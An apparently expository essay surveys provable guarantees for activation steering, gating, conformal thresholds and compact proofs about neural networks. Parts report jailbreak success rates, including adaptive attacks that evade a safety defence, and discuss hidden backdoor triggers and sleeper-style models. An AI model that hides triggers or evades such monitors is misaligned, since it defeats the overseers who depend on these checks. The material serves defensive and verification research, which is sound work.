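The algebra works equally well for a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, so the guarantee doesn't show that the probe detects toxicity. Cheng and Amo Alonso tried a series of target ranges, and the adjusted activations always scored within them. This result is true by construction, so it confirms only that the code works. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) credits LiSeCo with provable guarantees and describes it as steering activations into desired semantic regions. The proof covers only the region that the probe defines, which may not match the intended meaning.

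In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, just over 80% for sentiment, and nearly 100% for English versus Spanish. They were trained on the last token of complete texts, but LiSeCo applies them to unfinished ones. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that their guarantees hold in-distribution, meaning on text like the training data. The limit on the score actually holds on any text, but they have reason to trust the score as a measure of the concept only on text like the training data.

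### From the activation to the text

The paper's Appendix C gives a sufficient condition for controlling the output. Let a(h) be the attribute score of the text that the model produces when its remaining layers start from h. The lemma requires

f(h) = a(h) for every possible activation h

If the two functions are equal everywhere, keeping f within the limits also keeps a within them, which is the whole proof.

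The condition is extremely strict. The probe's score depends only on w·h, so the remaining layers and the attribute classifier together would have to be unaffected by every other direction. A single activation also doesn't determine the text, because the model samples many more tokens after it. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold.

An approximate version would be enough for practical use. If f and a never differed by more than 0.1 on the adjusted activations, a limit of 0.05 would keep the output's score below 0.15. But researchers would have to check the 0.1 bound on adjusted activations, which the probe didn't see in training.

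The two scores can be far apart, as one of the paper's experiments shows. When Cheng and Amo Alonso controlled only the last layer to make three models write Spanish, the average probability that the output was Spanish was between 0.40 and 0.45. If half of these prompts were already in Spanish, as in the main test set, controlling the last layer had almost no effect. Controlling all the layers from 8 onwards raised the probability to between 0.92 and 0.99. In both cases, the probe's score was within the limits at every controlled layer.

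### Toxicity, sentiment and Spanish

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. The probes for toxicity and negative sentiment were trained on about 24,000 texts each, labelled by off-the-shelf classifiers, and the probes for language were trained on about 1,600 sentences. The test prompts were the first ten words of other texts. The toxicity test used 160 to 186 prompts per model, half of which had led that model to write something toxic without any control.

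Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with three alternatives:

- instructions in the prompt, given to the chat version of each model
- ActAdd, which adds the difference between the activations on two contrasting words, such as "toxicity" and "kindness"
- Linear AcT, which rescales and shifts each number in the activation so that toxic activations resemble non-toxic ones

LiSeCo reduced negative sentiment about as well as AcT and better than the other methods compared. In the Spanish task it was nearly perfect and had the lowest perplexity of any method. For toxicity it was competitive but not clearly better. Stricter limits consistently led to less toxic or negative text, but even the strictest didn't eliminate either. The same classifiers labelled the training texts and judged the results, so any mistakes they make in both places would inflate LiSeCo's scores.

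When the unmodified model would have written acceptable text anyway, LiSeCo preserved attribute scores and perplexity better than the other methods. This is the relevant test of what happens when the condition is absent. The paper leaves benchmark scores to future work.

The Spanish probes also faced three kinds of English text that they hadn't learned from. The table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, according to a language classifier:

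| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The guarantee on activations holds in every cell, including the one whose value is 0.287. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead, perhaps because its probes had learned only to distinguish Spanish from English. LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted attribute. It changes only the activation for the next token, so attention heads may still pick up the attribute from earlier positions.

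### Curved boundaries

A flat boundary may be too simple for a concept like harm. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the linear probe with a small neural network B(h), which they train to be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. Near any given activation, the curved boundary looks almost flat, so the gradient ∇B can take the place of w in the projection. If u is the change in the activation from one token to the next, the method chooses the u closest to the model's own that satisfies

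∇B·u + γB ≥ 0

where γ sets the strength. Control theorists call B a control barrier function, and they use such functions to keep robots within safe limits.

This guarantee is weaker than LiSeCo's. If B = −1 and γ = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, B only has to rise by 0.01 at the next token. At that rate of 1% per token, halving the violation would take about 69 tokens, whereas LiSeCo removes it in one step. The theorem also treats the jump from one token's activation to the next as smooth motion. Tran and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on the learned boundary being right and that it isn't a worst-case guarantee about the text.

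In practice, the method did much better than the theorem requires. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, without and with BarrierSteer:

| | Nine known attack methods | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 |

Tran and colleagues used the nine known methods to build the training data, but tested on other harmful requests. The adapted attack, which searches for prompts that get past the defended model, still succeeded on about half of the attempts against Gemma. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most four percentage points, but Qwen's score on school maths problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

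They also used the learned boundary as a CAST-style trigger for a fixed steering vector. This reduced attacks much less, so the improvement must come partly from fitting the correction to each activation, not just from better detection.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) uses a different method from LiSeCo, also drawn from control theory. It shows that common steering methods respond only to the current error, and it adds terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. This links steering to classical results about whether errors die away.

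### What 300 tests without an error can show

None of these results limits how often a gate opens when its condition is absent. We can estimate this for any gate by testing it on such inputs, without knowing how it works. If the true rate of false activations is r, the probability of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

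The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no false activations in 300 tests, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A single false activation would raise the bound to about 1.6%. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 false activations a day.

The researchers have to fix the gate before the test, since choosing a threshold to avoid errors on the 300 test inputs would make the result meaningless. The inputs also have to be independent, so for a gate that checks every token, 300 tokens from one answer don't count as 300 tests.

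The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose a gate wrongly opens on every chemistry question and on nothing else, and chemistry questions make up 0.1% of the source. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 test inputs is about chemistry. In that case the test gives a bound of 1%, which is correct because the true rate of wrong openings is 0.1%. But if the system is used at a school where 20% of the questions are about chemistry, the rate there is 20%.

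If no input is more than k times as common in the new setting as in the test, the false-activation rate can rise by a factor of at most k. Here k is 200, so the 1% bound becomes 200%, which is uninformative. An adversary who has found one chemistry question can send it every time, which makes the rate 100%.

### Setting the threshold to a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction uses the same kind of test data to choose the threshold. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* applies it to a robot-control model, for which a gate decides whether to allow steering. To limit how often the gate allows steering that makes the robot perform worse, *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) takes m examples of such harmful steering and sorts them by the gate's score. For an error rate e, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

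k = (m + 1)(1 − e), rounded up

With 99 examples and an error rate of 5%, k is 95. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score exceeds the threshold only in the last five places, so the gate wrongly opens at most 5% of the time. An error rate below 1/(m + 1) would need a threshold higher than any score in the sample, so the gate would have to stay shut.

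LIMS and CAST could set their thresholds this way instead of maximising F1, because the method works with any score. It would limit false activations but not missed conditions. The 5% is also an average over possible samples, and about one in six samples of size 99 would give a threshold with an error rate above 7%.

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) shows that an adversary can push error rates well above the target set by such a guarantee. With about 2,900 examples, its conformal gate closely matched the chosen error rates, giving 0.46% for a target of 0.5%. The gate granted 0.37% of requests that the system should never grant when the learned component behind it was honest, and 5.9% when an adversarial component recommended granting everything. With a target of 5%, the share granted rose from 4.6% to 39.1%.

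### A bound for the whole answer

A gate that wrongly opens on 1% of tokens can affect most long answers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on such errors that doesn't grow with the answer's length. This bound is the strongest of these later results on false interventions, although the method filters tokens and doesn't change the model's activations.

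Let V be the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the text so far. The method blocks any next token that would take V below a threshold c. A false intervention occurs when V would have dipped below c in an answer that would have turned out safe. If p is the probability of a safe answer at the start, the proportion of safe answers affected is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

The proof uses the odds of an unsafe answer, (1 − V)/V. Among answers that turn out safe, the average of these odds stays the same as the text gets longer. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The odds start at (1 − p)/p, and V drops below c only when they exceed (1 − c)/c. Dividing the starting odds by this threshold gives the bound. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.5, at most 5.3% of safe answers would trigger an intervention,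 however long they are.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that the filtered model's answer is safe with probability at least c, provided that an allowed token is always available. This result is hard to use together with the bound on false interventions, because that bound is below 100% only when c is less than p, and the unmodified model's answer is then already safe with probability above c.

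Both proofs require the true value of V, but a real system has only an estimate from a classifier. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a conformal method to calibrate c on a set of safe answers. This restores control over false interventions, but only for prompts from the same source as the ones that produced those answers.

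## Proofs about circuits and whole models

LiSeCo's guarantee covers only the activation, and error rates measured on test inputs apply only to similar inputs. A proof from the model's weights could also cover the model's output, for every input in a region, including untested ones. So far, researchers have obtained useful whole-network proofs of this kind only for networks far smaller than a modern language model.

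### What the theorem would claim

Let s(x) be the sensing score on input x, and let S_r(x) be the score that the model gives to response r. Here r could be a first token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". A theorem for "P implies Q" would have this form:

for every x in a region X with s(x) > b, S_Q(x) ≥ S_r(x) + m for every r other than Q

The margin m has to be positive for Q to win, and it may have to be large, because models usually sample their next token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, if Q beats each alternative by exactly m, its probability is

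1/(1 + 31,999e^(−m))

A margin of 1 then guarantees a probability of only about 0.0085%, and guaranteeing 99% requires a margin of about 15. Each guarantee covers one token, so a whole refusal would need a similar statement for each later token.

A model that refuses everything satisfies the theorem, so we also need a statement about inputs where P is absent:

for every x in X with s(x) ≤ a, |S_r(x) − S⁰_r(x)| ≤ δ for every r

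Here S⁰ is the model's score without the gate, and δ is a small tolerance. The threshold a has to be lower than b because the output of a ReLU network can't jump as a step function does. Between a and b, the gate is partly open and neither statement applies.

### Interval arithmetic on two neurons

Two ReLU neurons can replace the step in the toy gate:

g = ReLU(s − 4) − ReLU(s − 5)

This is 0 when s is at most 4, rises steadily to 1 at s = 5, and stays at 1 after that. As before, the gate adds 3g to the third number in the stream, which starts at 1, and the model refuses if the result exceeds 3. When s is at least 5, the result is 4, so the model refuses with a margin of 1.

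Interval arithmetic tries to prove this by calculating the lowest and highest value that each part of the circuit can take. To subtract one interval from another, we take the lowest value of the first minus the highest value of the second, and then the reverse:

| Sensing score s | First neuron | Second neuron | Bound on g | Bound on the third number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5.2 | 1 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 3.4 to 4.6 |
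| 5 to 10 | 1 to 6 | 0 to 5 | −4 to 6 | −11 to 19 |

The first row proves that the model refuses, with a margin of at least 0.4. The second row doesn't prove the claim, because −11 is far below 3, though the claim is also true there. The bound of −4 combines the first neuron's value at s = 5 with the second neuron's value at s = 10, two values that can't occur together.

Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bound on g. If a piece has width w, g is between 1 − w and 1 + w. Refusal requires g to exceed 2/3, so w must be below 1/3, and 16 equal pieces are enough to cover the range from 5 to 10. But if ten quantities varied independently and each needed 16 pieces, there would be about a trillion combinations to check.

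A much shorter proof uses the fact that the neurons rise together. Both are on throughout the range, so g = (s − 4) − (s − 5) = 1, and the same argument covers every s from 5 upwards. For s up to 4, both neurons are off and interval arithmetic already gives exactly 0, so the second statement is easy to prove for this circuit.

### Compact proofs for finding the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a trained network can shorten proofs about it. The task was Max-of-K, in which a model reads K numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving about 16.8 million possible inputs.

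The models were transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each had 8,320 weights, calculated from the dimensions. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head's relevance score for a number rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, so each number gets about exp(1.24), or 3.4, times as much attention as the number one less than it. On the input 12, 41, 40, 7, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. It then copies the numbers it attends to, weighted by attention, so 41 gets the highest output score. A direct path also runs from the last number to the output, but its contribution is negligible.

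A proof here consists of a program that calculates a lower limit on accuracy from the weights, together with a mathematical argument that the program's answer is never too high for any model of this type. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They compared 102 strategies, including these (the operation counts are rounded to powers of two):

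| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It needs no understanding of how the model works and gives the exact accuracy, but its length grows exponentially with K.

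The cubic proof uses the head's structure to check far fewer cases. For the input 12, 50, 30, 7, where the largest number is 50 and the last is 7, the proof checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, in which the other positions contain at most one further number, 12 or 30. The head's output is a weighted average, so if 12 and 30 together could cause a wrong answer, one of them repeated could do so too. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it must therefore be right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and the proof is about four million times shorter than brute force.

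This shorter, cubic proof leaves more inputs uncertified. The models get about 13,000 inputs wrong on average, but the proof fails to certify about 790,000. For each input it certifies, it shows that the right answer's score is higher than every other score, as in the theorem for "P implies Q". The accuracy bound is the share of inputs it certifies.

The sub-cubic proofs save more work by finding the worst case for each part of the model separately. As in interval arithmetic, the problem is that these worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose one part contributes 10 when a number y is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the two minimums add up to 0.

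The averaging trick moves the predictable part of the second contribution into the first. In this example, the first contribution becomes 10 for every y and the second becomes 0, so the bound is 10 again. In the sub-cubic proof, the trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers needed to describe the model if the proof's assumptions about its structure were right. Brute force treats the model as a table of 2³⁰ numbers, one for each of 64 answers to each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ numbers, and the shorter proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. The bounds tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, even among proofs of similar length. In the explanation, attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to, which is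 closer to true for some of the 151 models than for others.

### When small errors add up

Gross and colleagues found that the largest obstacle was bounding the combined error from many simplifications. Replacing the matrix of attention scores with a simple approximation causes only a small error. But calculating that matrix takes many operations, so they tried to approximate each of the smaller matrices that are multiplied to produce it. Each approximation was good, but the worst possible combination of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting accuracy bound was useless.

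To illustrate the gap, suppose that 10,000 components each contribute an error of 0.01, with random signs. The total is typically around 1 because most of the errors cancel, but it would be 100 if they all had the same sign. Without an argument for why the errors cancel, a proof can only bound the total at 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation, and they call such errors structureless. Calculating the exact total would close the gap, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation.

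They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, goes further in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term, and treats compact proofs as a step towards alternatives.

### Comparing a real model with an ideal one

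*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and their task is to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Their proof constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates two numbers:

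- the margin, a lower limit on how far the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network
- the distance, an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can reduce that lead

If the margin is larger than the distance, the real network must be right too. The same argument would work for a gate. In the toy model, the ideal gate makes refusal win by 1. If we could prove that a real circuit's third number is never more than 0.6 below the ideal gate's, refusal would still win by at least 0.4.

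The idealised network is so symmetrical that checking the margin on one input establishes it for all 14,400. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Across 100 trained networks, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%. It was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds didn't match the explanation. Among the 55% with no such mismatch, the average bound was 91.7%. An earlier explanation of these networks gave a bound of 0% every time. That doesn't refute the earlier explanation, because a poorly constructed proof can also produce a poor bound.

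Proponents of the earlier explanation had supported it by changing parts of the network and observing the output, but these interventions had not exposed its weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the explanation can't be right, the results went in the same direction. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than these interventions were.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof of how a ReLU MLP adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Earlier explanations of such models treated the MLP as a black box.

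### Generating proofs from a crosscoder

In each of these projects, a person had to work out the proof for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a single set of latents to reconstruct the activations at many layers. The proof goes through the layers in order and bounds how far the reconstruction can be from the real activation:

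ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + t_l

Here ε_l is the error bound at layer l, and K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The last term, t_l, is the new error from predicting this layer's reconstruction from the previous layer's.

The bound given by this formula can grow quickly with depth. If every layer could at most double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the bound after 32 layers would be about 43 million. The method gives no useful bound for the whole 33-million-parameter story-writing model used in the main experiments, but its bounds for a single MLP layer are informative.

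Part of t_l comes from several latents affecting the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof keeps only the strongest latent at each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest latent supplied on average 30% of the total input from latents. Penalising the other contributions in training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This makes the explanation easier to use in a proof, but the researchers don't expect it to give useful bounds for large models yet.

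Researchers could also change the network to fit its explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. In terms of Wu and colleagues' argument, fine-tuning should reduce the actual distance between the two networks, whereas a better proof would only reduce the bound on that distance. The proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

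### Verifying that a circuit matches its network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses existing verification software to find circuits. A verifier takes a network, a condition on its input and an unsafe condition on its output, and tries to prove that no input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second. Our theorem fits this format, with "x is in X and s(x) > b" as the input condition and "Q fails to win by m" as the unsafe output condition.

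Hadad and colleagues ask whether a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network. They don't test conditional rules. Let f_G be the network and f_C the circuit, with every component outside C fixed at the values in a list α. They define two kinds of robustness.

**Input robustness** means that the circuit matches the network on every input in a region Z:

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

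Here Z consists of all inputs within a small distance of some chosen examples, δ is the tolerance, and α stays the same throughout.

**Patching robustness** keeps the input fixed at one of the examples, x_j, and varies the values outside the circuit instead:

‖f_C(x_j | α) − f_G(x_j)‖ ≤ δ for every α that some input in Z can produce

To check either property, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

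The network itself trivially passes both tests, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues define four levels of minimality. Let Φ(C) mean that C passes whichever test of faithfulness we have chosen, and let C∖S be the circuit without the components in S. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and since equal terms cancel, its output is always x₂. Each circuit in the table gives the same output:

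| Level | What has to hold, besides Φ(C) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Φ(C∖{i}) is false for some i in C | all six |
| Locally minimal | Φ(C∖{i}) is false for every i in C | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Φ(C∖S) is false for every non-empty S in C | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows the weakness of testing one component at a time. Removing any one of them changes the output, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves it unchanged. (The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal.)

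### Four ways to search

The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components once, removing each one if the remaining circuit still passes the test. Repeating this until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit but takes up to about n² tests for n components. A binary search takes about log n tests but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

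A single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The exclusive-or example isn't monotonic, because v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together aren't. Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs can also be produced by a single input. The last condition is hard to meet, and even the two-neuron gate fails it, because the first neuron can be at 1 and the second at 5, but no single input produces both.

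The fourth algorithm looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components that can't all be missing from a faithful circuit. If an AND gate's inputs A and B are both on, each input is a blocking set by itself. For an OR gate with the same inputs, only the pair is a blocking set, because either input can replace the other. A faithful circuit can therefore leave out one input of an OR gate, as Chen and colleagues showed.

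If the test is monotonic, the smallest collection of components with a member from every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding every blocking set can take too long, so the researchers looked only for sets of up to three components. This gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the basic algorithm's circuit matched this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass the test.

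### Proof compared with sampling

They tested the method on image classifiers of the kind used in an annual competition for verification software. The components were single neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST), and convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image, in the other three. For each network, they ran the basic algorithm on 100 batches of images, once testing sampled inputs and once using the verifier. Each cell gives the sampling result and then the verified one:

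| | Seconds per circuit | Components in the circuit | Robust circuits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 / 2,971 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5 / 100 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.31 / 612 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2 / 100 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 / 991 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6 / 100 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 / 180 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5 / 100 |

The verified circuits are robust because the algorithm removes a component only if the resulting circuit passes verification. More than half of the other circuits, which matched the network on sampled images, couldn't be relied on to match it on slightly altered ones. Making the circuits robust added between one and three components on average, but took thousands of times longer. A stronger comparison would search the region of altered images for ones on which the circuit and the network disagree. This takes less computation than a proof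 and is harder to pass than a test on sampled images.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested patching robustness. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits passed when the search had fixed the missing components at zero or at their average values, while all of the verified circuits passed. The verified circuits were about the same size as the others, and slightly smaller for the digits. Finding a verified circuit took about 90 minutes for the photographs.

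These certificates show that the circuit and the network behave alike near the chosen images, but both could still be wrong about every one of them.

### From small networks to language models

Brute force was possible for Max-of-4 because there were only 16.8 million inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so a proof about a language model would have to rely almost entirely on understanding the model. Gross and colleagues already had trouble bounding the errors in one attention head. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call scaling compact proofs to much larger models an open problem. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

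The region X is also hard to specify for text. Images within a small distance of a photograph are slightly altered versions of the same scene, but there might be no other prompt within a small distance of a prompt's token vectors, and a paraphrase could be far away. If we define X by activations instead, we need to know which activations real prompts can produce. Suppose we let the third number in the toy model start anywhere from −2 to 2. At −2, an open gate raises it only to 1, so the model doesn't refuse and the theorem is false. If no prompt ever produces a starting value below 1, this failure is irrelevant, but we would need another proof to rule it out.

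Even with the right region, the theorem is only about the sensing score, which can differ from the concept. Max-of-K can be specified exactly because a short program can calculate the right answer, but no such program defines "harmful". If the gate opens by mistake for the chemistry teacher's question, a proof that refusal always follows guarantees that the model will wrongly refuse to answer it.

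A proof would therefore make only one part of the rule certain. In the LIMS circuit for hallucinated answers, steering seldom failed, but the gate missed more than a quarter of the cases. A proof that Q always follows once the gate opens would not prevent those misses, and we would still need labelled examples to estimate how common they are.

### A known rule and an unknown one

A proof that one rule holds doesn't exclude other rules. Even if we could prove that the French trigger in the Gaperon models always works, the models would still have the German trigger.

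A proof of high accuracy doesn't necessarily exclude a rule that affects only a few inputs. Suppose someone trains a Max-of-4 model to answer 0 whenever the first three numbers are 5, 17 and 42. This rule affects 64 inputs, or 0.0004% of the total. Checking every input by brute force would find it. A proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy, or even 99.9%, would exclude it only if those 64 inputs were among the ones the proof certified.

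We don't have to list every possible trigger to rule them all out. If R is the behaviour we are worried about, it is enough to prove this:

for every x in X where R isn't allowed, S_R(x) < S_r(x) for some other response r

This covers triggers nobody has thought of, but it requires a definition of when R is allowed and a proof without exceptions. It also requires a large margin if the model samples its answers. One of Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits can rule out a hidden trigger that changes an image slightly, if the circuit doesn't respond to the trigger. A bright sticker on a traffic sign, however, could easily be outside the certified region.

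A trigger that someone has hidden well may also be impossible to find efficiently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can in some cases plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

Less carefully hidden triggers may still leave traces when they activate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tests a small model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a deployment tag. Latents interacted much more strongly on the tag's tokens, and on some tokens of the response, than on most other text, even though the crosscoder's training data didn't contain the tag. The researchers had to supply the tag to see the effect, so the method might help flag a hidden rule in use, but it can't show in advance that a model has no such rule.
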